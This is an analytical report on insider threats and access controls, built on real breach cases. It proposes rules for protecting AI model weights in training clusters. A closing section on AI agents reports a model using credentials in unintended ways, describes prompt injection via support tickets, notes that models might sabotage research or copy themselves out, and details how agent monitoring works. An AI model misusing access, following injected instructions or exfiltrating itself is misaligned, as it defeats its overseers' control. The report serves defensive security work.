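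Insurance data suggest a much smaller benefit from MFA. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, describes how the insurance broker Marsh compared companies' answers about 11 controls with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded functions, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Companies that used MFA were only 1.44 times less likely to do so, the smallest difference for any of the 11 controls. The review suggests that companies may apply MFA unevenly, or that Marsh's large clients may face more capable attackers.

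Part of the gap may exist because an attacker needs to get into only one account, so a control can protect almost every account and still leave the company exposed. If MFA fails 1.4% of the time and the attacker has 50 employees' passwords, the chance of getting into at least one account is 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about one in two. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is only roughly true.

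### Just-in-time access and slower repairs

If access rights had lasted only as long as a task, Snowden could not have searched colleagues' drives whenever he liked, though he could still have downloaded pages that were open to him anyway. The same limit would have restricted the support tools at Twitter, and at Okta in 2022, to accounts for which the employee had a current case. Sharp would have had to file a recorded request before accessing his key at three in the morning. If the hacker's story is true, the vault login in Uber's script would have been useless until someone activated it, unless Uber had exempted the script.

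Granting administrators their rights only temporarily, when they need them, might have helped Stryker. The attacker might have captured an account that could not wipe anything at the time, and requesting that power would have been a warning. Okta's customers would have gained less, because intruders reached BeyondTrust within half an hour, when the administrator might still have held temporary rights. The Treasury would not have benefited, because the stolen key belonged to software, which may need its rights at any hour.

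Some evidence supports reducing permissions in general. In Marsh's data, privileged access management ranked second of the 11 controls, with a figure of 2.92. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined 157 known techniques for getting from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Restricting permissions helps against about 65% of them, and installing patches against about 10%. These are shares of techniques, not attacks, but Verizon also found that intruders exploited no software flaw at this stage in more than four out of five incidents. In 16% of the organisations for which it had maps of permissions, an intruder with an ordinary account had at least an 80% chance of reaching a key administrative account or system.

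The main objection is that temporary rights slow down repairs. An engineer who must request access during an outage loses time, and may lose far more if the outage has also broken the system that grants access. Cloudflare ran into this problem, and its *Code Orange* (2025) describes two network failures, one of about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025 and one of about 25 minutes on 5 December that affected 28% of the applications behind the network. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own security products, so a network-wide failure can block the engineers who need to fix it. Only a handful of people could use the emergency route, and it gave them few tools.

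Cloudflare reported the remedy in 2026 in a second *Code Orange* post. It built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services and rehearsed them on 7 April with more than 200 people. It did not say how much time it had lost under the old arrangement. The backup routes deal with the objection, but each is another way around the normal controls. A route that 200 people have practised is more useful in an outage than one that five people know about, but it is also easier for an intruder to learn about. Alerting the whole security team whenever anyone uses a backup route would add little burden, because legitimate use is rare and happens during outages the team already knows about.

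### Two-person approval and the habit of saying yes

Under a two-person rule, Snowden would have needed a colleague beside him each time he copied files to removable media. A trusting colleague might have agreed, but months of copying would have been hard to explain. Twitter's hackers would have had to control two employees' logins at once to take over a famous account. A second person could have questioned Sharp about the key. He could still have cloned code, because developers do that too often for approval to be practical.

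Uber could have required two people to approve the release of credentials for its identity provider and MFA service. Okta's customers could have required a second administrator to approve new accounts and login connections, which would have blocked some of the intruders' changes but not the theft of support files. If the Treasury had needed to approve each password reset by its supplier, the stolen key would probably not have been enough, unless the hackers also used the flaws in BeyondTrust's product. Stryker's attacker could have appointed his own approver, though this would have taken some time. An approval requirement would not have affected the Okta hackers of 2022, who only viewed what support engineers routinely view.

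These verdicts assume that approvers pay attention. The best measurements of this come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of those checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

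The required checks made no significant difference to the number of errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times those without a full check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so a modest benefit is possible. When nurses double-checked without being told to, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Those nurses may already have been more careful, but the result also fits the idea that people check better when they see a reason to.

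*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the required second check as "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat it for a familiar dose, saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An administrator who approves the same colleague's request every morning has a similar reason to stop reading it.

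A second, independent check helps, but less than one might expect. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, 82 nurses prepared medicines in simulations with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If two nurses missed errors independently, a pair would miss about 0.34 × 0.34, or 11%, and catch 89%. The pairs fell short of that partly because some nurses made less effort when they knew someone else would check too. The second check added about five minutes to each set of medicines and had no significant benefit for nurses with under five years' experience.

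Double-checking in hospitals is an imperfect comparison. A second nurse is looking for an honest mistake, while an approver may be reading a false request that an attacker wrote to sound routine. But requiring approval forces an outsider to involve a second person even if the approver is careless, whereas a careless second nurse does nothing to stop a wrong dose.

The studies suggest requiring approval only for rare, serious actions, so that each request seems unusual. They also suggest changing what the approver looks at. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, recommends that the second nurse compare the medicine with the original order before seeing the first nurse's result. For an administrator's request, this would mean opening the support ticket or phoning the requester instead of relying on the reason given in the request.

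### Stored secrets and stolen sessions

Okta's 2023 intruders would probably not have got in if the password had not been saved in a Google account. Even if they had, removing the tokens from support files would have protected the five customers whose sessions they took over. If BeyondTrust's intruders had found no key in the first asset they reached, they probably would not have got as far as the Treasury. Uber's hacker, by his own account, would have had only a contractor's access if he had not found stored credentials.

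Sharp's case is harder to judge, because a cloud administrator who finds no stored key can often create one. At Stryker, the passwords in the malware logs may have come from browsers that had saved them, but malware can also record a password as someone types it. The other three attacks did not depend on stored secrets. Snowden used his own rights and a password that a colleague typed in, Twitter's hackers got passwords by phone, and the hackers at Sitel found a session open.

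Attackers commonly look for such secrets at suppliers. According to Kutscher, they steal hard-coded keys from software companies and use them to get into the systems of those companies' customers, as happened to the Treasury. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts.

Another common statistic is weaker evidence than it looks. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* highlights that 73% of ransomware victims had a password leak or an infection with password-stealing malware in the previous year. But the same data show a median of seven leaks a year for small organisations and 20 for larger ones, so most organisations would have had a leak in any given year, whether or not anyone attacked them.

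Session binding would have helped only in the 2023 Okta breach, where copied cookies would soon have stopped working. Even then, the intruders would still have had the support files and the contact list. The hackers at Twitter and Uber logged in themselves, so the site would have bound the session to their own computers. The hackers at Sitel were already on the device the session would have been bound to. Snowden also worked from his own sessions, and the keys at Ubiquiti and BeyondTrust were not browser sessions. No public evidence suggests that Stryker's attacker stole a session, though a stolen session would explain how he got past MFA, if the company required it.

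The control deserves more attention than its appearance in one of eight cases suggests. Kutscher reports that attackers now get past standard defences by collecting session cookies and long-lived OAuth tokens. An OAuth token lets one online service act inside another without a browser, so binding a browser's cookie to a device does not protect the token.

### Logs and limits on bulk actions

A log that Sharp could not change would have exposed him sooner and cleared the colleagues he tried to implicate, but it would not have prevented the theft. Altered logs were not the problem in the other seven cases. Snowden worked on a machine that the NSA's logs did not fully cover. Twitter had records but did not act on them in time, and Okta's investigators searched the wrong logs in 2023. In Okta's 2022 breach, the evidence was on Sitel's computer, so a copy at Okta would have shortened the two-month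 delay but not the 25-minute intrusion. Uber reported no tampering, and Stryker's devices were lost within three hours.

Older logs might show whether the Treasury intrusion began in September. BeyondTrust kept its session records for up to 90 days, a standard period that Kutscher calls too short. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, so the records of how they got in had expired.

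Logs prevent more harm when someone monitors them. In Marsh's data, monitoring individual computers ranked third of the 11 controls and monitoring logs ranked fourth, both ahead of MFA.

A limit on bulk actions would have helped most at Stryker, where it could have protected almost every device. Twitter could have capped how many accounts' login details one employee could change in an hour, and Ubiquiti could have capped how many repositories one account could clone. A cap on how many secrets one login could fetch would have slowed the hacker who breached Uber. BeyondTrust could have limited how many customers' passwords one key could reset in a day. The NSA could not have capped transfers between servers without stopping Snowden from doing his job, but it could have capped copying to removable media.

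At Okta in 2023, a cap could have blocked the report listing nearly every support user, but it might not have stopped hackers from taking files from 134 customers over almost three weeks. In 2022, hackers opened two tenants, too few to exceed any workable cap.

Caps therefore work better against destruction than against slow theft. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's data lasted 122 days. A spy limited to 100 files a day could take 12,200 in that time, about four times as many as the Treasury lost. Stryker's attacker could not have worked that slowly, because the company would have noticed after the first few hundred laptops were erased.

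### How typical these cases are

Insiders make up a quarter of these cases but a much smaller share of breaches in general. Deliberate misuse by insiders accounts for just under 4% of the more than 22,000 breaches in Verizon's figures, which mostly cover November 2024 to October 2025. The motive in 60% of those misuse cases was convenience, such as emailing work home, so thieves like Sharp are rarer still. The true share may be higher, because misuse of legitimate access is hard to detect.

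The attackers' routes in also differ. Excluding employees' mistakes and misuse, attackers first got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13%, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* notes that flaws led the list for the first time in the report's 19 years. Of the six outsider cases here, only the BeyondTrust breach is known to have begun with a software flaw.

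Companies that adopt all seven controls still need to install patches, because unpatched flaws are the most common way in for attackers. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* ranks patching and reducing what is exposed to attack as the two most effective measures. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of actively exploited flaws in 2025.

Stolen identities matter more once an intruder is inside. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, says in its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) that weaknesses in how organisations manage identities played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations. This does not contradict Verizon's 13%, which counts only the first step of an attack.

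The eight cases are more typical in their dependence on suppliers. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) reports that outside companies played a part in 15% of breaches in Verizon's 2024 data and 30% in 2025. The share reached 48% in 2026. Sitel and BeyondTrust were such suppliers, as was Okta to the five customers whose sessions the intruders took over.

These datasets also have gaps. Verizon combines reports from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, insurers and police, while Mandiant counts only cases that it investigated. Verizon counts an attack as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised person. If the attacker who erased Stryker's computers copied no data, Verizon would classify the attack as an incident rather than a breach.

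Hindsight makes the controls look more effective than they would have been. The verdicts in the table depend on each organisation running the control properly and on the attacker not trying something else. But the NSA marked as complete some reforms that its auditors judged ineffective, and if Twitter had required hardware keys, the callers might have phoned the help desk and claimed to have lost one.

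Failed attacks would be a useful check on which controls work, but companies seldom publish them. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned that some Lapsus$ attacks had failed, and found that organisations with several mature layers of defence held up best. Controlled evidence is scarcer. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* found no randomised trial of any security control, and no results for session binding or limits on bulk actions. Researchers tend to study what they can measure by scanning a company from the internet, and those scans can't detect most of the controls that matter in these eight cases.

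## Applying the lessons to AI training clusters

A training cluster is a group of servers, often thousands, that work together on one AI model. Each server holds several accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic AI models need. None of the eight attackers targeted a training cluster, but cluster administrators use the same kinds of tools as administrators at Ubiquiti and Stryker. How far the lessons apply depends on what those tools can access.

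### What a cluster administrator can reach

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. Administrators work mostly from the management zone, where they configure servers, assign storage, manage identities and check audit records.

The storage zone holds the model weights. The cluster regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a fault. A storage administrator can copy and read a checkpoint like any other set of files, unless the company encrypts it with a key she cannot use.

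The weights are also in the accelerators' memory, because an accelerator must load them to compute with them. They are normally unencrypted there, so an administrator with root access to the server may be able to read them even if the stored files are encrypted. Confidential computing reduces this risk by processing data in a protected part of the hardware that even the data centre's operators cannot read. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable governments, identifies gaps in current accelerators. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depends on the server's ordinary processor, and suppliers do not promise that it will withstand a physical attack.

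The job scheduler decides which programs run on which servers. A training job needs permission to read the weights, so someone who controls the scheduler may be able to run their own program with that permission, even without direct access to the storage. Every server in the job also runs the training code, so a malicious change to that code could copy the weights or alter what the model learns.

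Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, change how it starts up and update its firmware (the built-in software beneath the operating system). The controller works independently of the operating system, so the operating system's access rules and logs do not cover it. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. An administrator who can command every controller at once has much the same power as the attacker who wiped Stryker's laptops.

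The identity provider and the logs matter for the same reasons as in other systems. A laboratory that counts only the people allowed to open the weights folder will miss everyone who can reach the weights through the scheduler, the code or the controllers, just as counting only Twitter's support staff would have missed its engineers.

### What differs from the eight cases

A cluster's most valuable asset is its model weights, a single set of very large files. The AI company Anthropic described model weights as several terabytes in a risk report of February 2026. A thief with a twentieth of a model's weights cannot run the model, whereas each of Snowden's documents and Uber's passwords was useful on its own. The size of the files therefore gives defenders time, provided the files stay in the cluster. However, a leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft said in *Security*, a talk from May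 2025, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

Training methods do not have this natural protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, points out that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen. Slowing down large transfers will not prevent this.

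Researchers also need unusually broad access. A Twitter support worker needed to open one user's account at a time, but a researcher may have to retrain a model, test it or examine its internal workings, all of which use the weights. Administrators have to intervene often. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in these data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks.

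Finally, a company cannot recall or disable stolen weights. After their breaches, Uber changed its keys, Okta revoked its customers' session tokens and Stryker rebuilt its systems, but someone who steals a model can keep running it on their own hardware, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. The closest parallel is Snowden's documents, which the government could not get back. Controls that prevent or slow copying are therefore more useful for a cluster than controls that reveal it afterwards.

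### Access to the weights

The design proposed here has seven rules, each drawn from one or more of the cases. It assumes that every administrator already logs in with a hardware key from a computer the company manages.

The first rule is that nobody has standing access to the weights. This rule comes from Snowden's case, in which his access rights never expired. In the cluster, only the programs that train and run the model can normally read the weights. An administrator who needs to read or move them requests access to one set of files for a stated purpose, and that access expires after an hour.

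This is practical because most repairs do not involve reading the weights. An administrator can replace a failed server or restart a job, and the training program will load the last checkpoint itself. But someone could also gain access to the weights by changing the scheduler's permissions, the code that handles weights, the controllers' firmware or the roles in the identity provider, so each of these changes also needs a temporary grant.

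The second rule is that someone from another team must approve the request. Sharp was responsible for Ubiquiti's cloud security, so a colleague on his own team might well have trusted him. Barrett and colleagues also warn about engineers who cannot refuse their manager, which is another reason to choose an approver with a different manager. But someone outside the team will know less about the work and may approve whatever sounds technical, so the approver should read the original fault report, as the hospital studies suggest.

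An intruder with enough rights could appoint his own approver, as the Stryker attacker might have done. The cluster therefore needs the same one-day wait for new approvers, and whoever administers the identity provider should not be able to appoint them alone. Two colluding employees could still defeat the rule.

### Programs and suppliers

Programs need access to the weights at all hours, so no one can approve each use. The third rule, which follows from the breaches at Uber and BeyondTrust, is to give programs machine identities instead of stored secrets. The cluster's platform confirms which job is running and issues a short-lived token that opens only that job's checkpoints. Someone must own each identity and delete it when the work ends, or the company will end up with forgotten credentials like the four Cloudflare failed to replace.

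The token moves some of the risk to the scheduler, because anyone who can start a job under a trusted identity gets that identity's rights. A second approver should therefore have to confirm which job may use which identity. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues extend the idea to the hardware by having each accelerator prove its identity with a key built into the chip before it exchanges data with other accelerators. An intruder who controls the server's operating system then cannot impersonate an accelerator.

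The fourth rule is to treat support staff and suppliers as administrators, because the attackers at Twitter and Sitel got in through them. A cluster's owner depends on chip makers, storage companies and often a landlord who runs the building, and their engineers sometimes need to diagnose a fault. Under this rule, a supplier connects only when one of the owner's employees opens a session for a particular fault. The employee watches the work and closes the session afterwards. The employee should also check any diagnostic file before sending it, because a copy of an accelerator's memory may contain part of the model, just as the HAR files sent to Okta contained session tokens.

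An incident at Anthropic in 2026 resembled these cases on a smaller scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. The route stayed open for several weeks until April, when the first warning came from an outsider, as in Okta's 2023 breach. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any model weights.

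### Logs, limits and emergencies

The fifth rule is that separate staff run the logs, so no administrator can tamper with them as Sharp did at Ubiquiti. The logs should cover the scheduler, storage, identity provider and management controllers, and nobody should have rights on both the cluster and the log system. These staff should also run the test-file check that would have exposed Okta's logging gap in 2023.

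The sixth rule limits how much data can leave the cluster and how many machines one command can affect. Snowden's transfers set off no alarm because moving files was his job. A cap on outbound data slows both theft and legitimate work, so it does not have to distinguish between them. The company should enforce the cap in network equipment that cluster administrators cannot reconfigure alone.

Stryker's losses are the reason for the limit on commands. On a cluster of 5,000 servers, the company could require a second approval for reinstalling or updating the firmware of more than 50 servers in an hour. Staff could still handle ordinary hardware failures without that approval. The company could also keep deleted checkpoints recoverable for a week, so that an attacker could not destroy months of training in one night.

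The last rule is to have an emergency access route and practise using it. Twitter's lockout of its own staff and Cloudflare's outages show the need for one. Two people from different teams could hold offline hardware keys that together restore the identity provider and the scheduler. Every use of these keys should alert all security staff. The keys should not lift the cap on outbound data or give access to the weights, because restoring a service rarely requires sending a model out of the building. If a laboratory has to move a model quickly, such as when a data centre floods, two people can carry it out on encrypted disks.

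### How long a theft would take

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The time needed to copy them depends on the limit on outbound data.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 45% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.45% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.045% |

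The cap and the temporary grant reinforce each other. At 100 megabits per second, a thief who takes over an administrator's account during a one-hour grant can copy at most 45 gigabytes, or 4.5% of the model. He could copy all of it in less than a day if the grant didn't expire, and might need only the hour if the transfer rate weren't capped.

Temporary grants also reduce the number of hours in which a stolen account is useful. Fifty administrators with standing access create 50 × 168 = 8,400 account-hours of exposure a week. If each instead receives three one-hour grants a week, the total falls to 150, a reduction of 98%.

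The risk does not fall by 98%, however, because an insider can choose the hour when he has access, and an outsider with a stolen account can request a grant himself. The calculation also leaves out the programs that can read the weights all week, and anyone who can reach them through the scheduler or a management controller.

A cap on transfer speed would not stop a thief from copying the model in pieces over repeated access grants. At 100 megabits per second he would need 23 grants, which an administrator who receives three a week would have by the eighth week. The system should therefore track each person's total transfers over several months. It also has to apply the cap to the cluster's total traffic, because 23 connections, each allowed 100 megabits per second, could together copy the model in an hour.

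Compressing the weights shortens every transfer time in the table. If the weights use 16 bits per number and the thief reduces them to four, the model shrinks to 250 gigabytes and takes 5.6 hours to transfer at 100 megabits per second, though it may perform somewhat worse. Larger models take proportionally longer. Network limits don't prevent physical theft, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and Snowden carried his files out of the building.

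A patient thief might use only a tenth of a 10-megabit allowance to hide among legitimate traffic. The theft would then take 93 days, less than the 122-day median for espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data. A cap therefore gives defenders more time to detect a theft but cannot replace detection.

A company also can't lower the cap indefinitely, because answers to users have to leave the cluster too. An answer of about 500 words is roughly three kilobytes, so 10 megabits per second would carry about 400 such answers a second. That is plenty for internal research but may be too little for a popular public service, and images and video need far more bandwidth.

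### What laboratories and official bodies have published

The public discussion of these measures owes much to a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which treats model weights as the asset to protect and defines five security levels, from defence against amateurs to defence against the most capable governments. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's newsletter highlighted three steps that companies could take immediately: letting fewer people access the weights, starting programmes against insider threats and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

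In October 2024, Anthropic planned to remove persistent high-privilege access to its weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reported that any employee needing access had to use a hardware key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and that the permission then expired automatically. These controls closely match the first two rules, although the report did not specify that the second person must belong to another team. It also listed exceptions to the controls and ways around them as problems Anthropic still had to address.

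Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, described an effort begun in April that reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Some of that access had therefore remained after the 2025 reforms. The two reports may be consistent, because a person can administer a server without having permission to open the weights on it. But administering the server may be enough to reach the weights, as the management controllers show.

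Thiergart and colleagues go further, requiring that at least one of the two approvers for operations on the weights be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Their draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Anyone without that clearance, including a supplier's engineer, needs a continuous escort in the protected area.

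In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief would struggle to copy a model before anyone noticed. By August 2026 it had set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. A cap on the amount of data leaving still helps if an intruder misuses a permitted destination, because blocking restricts only where data can go. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap and would send larger transfers on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this works only if models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate limits more cautiously, as an option for some high-security data centres.

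Anthropic's February 2026 report also described two measures against stolen credentials. Privileged cloud accounts require a new login every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks. A similar network restriction protected Okta in the Salesloft Drift attack.

The largest gap concerns insiders. Anthropic's 2025 security standard does not aim to stop what it calls sophisticated insiders, a term it defines by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. This includes cluster administrators, so an employee in the position of Snowden or Sharp would fall outside the standard. Until an amendment on 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government. The employees now excluded still need a second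 person's approval, but Anthropic did not claim that such controls would stop them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a more demanding goal for the whole industry. It recommends that once AI can automate AI research, companies should limit the ability of all staff, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical employees, to misuse models internally. It also recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic keeps these recommendations separate from its own plans and says it cannot commit to them alone. But its October 2026 roadmap does include a related goal for the company. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all critical AI development and to be using AI tools to search them for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems.

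Vetting may not fill the gap. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of background checks and monitoring, but leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. Government vetting can also fail, as it did when the NSA never learned of the CIA's concerns about Snowden.

Official standards are still at the draft stage. Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that there were no established security standards specific to AI data centres. The same month, NIST (2026) scheduled workshop talks on a RAND standard for the third security level, the SL5 draft and a proposed framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Until an outside body can audit laboratories against such a standard, the public has to rely on the laboratories' own descriptions of their security. The NSA's record after Snowden is a reason for caution about such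 descriptions.

### Researchers' objections about lost speed

The main objection to these rules is that they slow research down, and for some of the rules this objection is strong. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding next to the weights and require staff to test and sign every program before it runs there. Researchers who study a model's inner workings usually run a few lines of code, look at the result, then change the code and try again. If each attempt needs a review, an afternoon's work could take weeks. Their draft allows faster experiments elsewhere on the protected network and on less sensitive models, but some questions can only be answered with the most capable model.

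The ban on direct network links between protected sites could be an even greater burden. Companies increasingly train one model across several data centres, which must exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule might make this infeasible and list the problem among their open questions.

The burden of approvals depends on how often people need them. Suppose each request takes five minutes from the requester and five from the approver. With three grants each a week, approvals for the 50 administrators would take 25 hours a week in total, or half an hour per administrator. But if 300 researchers each needed ten grants a day, approvals would take 2,500 hours a week, more than eight hours per researcher, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests.

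Approval therefore suits the rare occasions when someone needs to copy or open the weights directly. For daily work, researchers need tools that run an experiment on the model and return the result without giving them the weights. Anthropic proposed such tools in its 2024 plan. These tools take time to build, and researchers will look for ways around any that are slow or lack a function they need.

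Delays during a fault also cost money. If a cluster has 10,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, ten idle minutes waste about $3,300. A laboratory can avoid most of this waste by letting administrators restart jobs and replace servers without approval, since neither task requires them to read the weights.

Anthropic's 2026 effort gives some idea of how much introducing such controls disrupts other work. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features and gave security priority over research where necessary. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. That disruption was a one-off, but the permanent loss of speed is harder to estimate. Anthropic has built prototypes of isolated environments to measure it, but its October update gave no figure. In May the company doubted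 that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, though by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Researchers at a competing laboratory may face none of these delays, so Anthropic will not promise to follow its strictest recommendations unilaterally. Competition is a weaker argument against running the logs separately, replacing stored secrets and limiting bulk commands, because these rules take little of researchers' time.

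### AI agents as privileged users

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task by running commands. Laboratories increasingly use agents to write code and manage infrastructure. OpenAI reported that agents ran commands on its research computers in July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson classify autonomous agents as potential insiders, alongside employees and contractors.

An agent with administrator rights can cause harm by misunderstanding its task or by pursuing it in ways nobody intended. Anthropic found that, in very rare cases, its model Claude Opus 4.6 used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. Outsiders can also deceive an agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. If an agent reads support tickets and can reset accounts, a false ticket could deceive it much as the phone calls deceived Twitter's employees.

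Each agent should have its own identity, linked to its task and to the person responsible for it. Letting the agent work in an engineer's session with the engineer's rights is easier, but the logs would then attribute everything to the engineer, and investigators would have the same trouble telling the two apart as Okta had in 2022. The platform can issue the agent a short-lived token, as it does for a training job, so the agent never handles a password it could reuse or reveal.

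The agent's rights should cover only its task and end when the task does. An agent that repairs failed servers may need to restart them and read their error messages, but it does not need access to the weights or the identity provider. It should also not be able to give rights to another agent or change its own. Limits on bulk commands matter more for agents than for people, because an agent can issue thousands of commands in a minute. The limits should apply to the combined commands of all the agents working for one person, since otherwise ten agents could do ten times the damage. Thiergart and colleagues would let AI systems run research experiments only in confined environments outside the area that holds the weights. They recognise that a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, but leave defences specific to that threat for later versions of their draft.

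Agents make approval harder because they generate so many requests. An engineer supervising 20 agents that each ask permission 30 times a day would face 600 requests, more than one a minute over an eight-hour day, which is too many to check properly. It is better to let agents carry out reversible actions within their limits and require human approval only for serious actions, such as moving weights, changing permissions or deleting checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson similarly recommend that a person give final approval for critical actions.

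Monitoring has to cover the rest. In February 2026, Anthropic used an AI model to check at least 10% of its coding agents' code edits and commands for most employees. The model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Another model filtered out common false alarms, and a researcher read summaries of the remaining cases and about 20 full transcripts. In one test, the monitor caught 91% of invented examples of subtle attacks. By August, Anthropic had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents, but much of it took place after the agent had acted. That may be soon enough to catch a slow theft of weights through a capped connection, but it is too late to stop a command that erases a cluster, so such a command has to wait for approval before it runs.

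A laboratory could also have one AI agent review another's requests. Unlike the nurses in the hospital studies, a program does not tire of reading the same form, and Anthropic already uses its Claude models to help review routine code changes. But two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, such as trusting a misleading document. An AI reviewer is useful for rejecting bad requests before they reach a person, but it should not count as the second approver for access to the weights.
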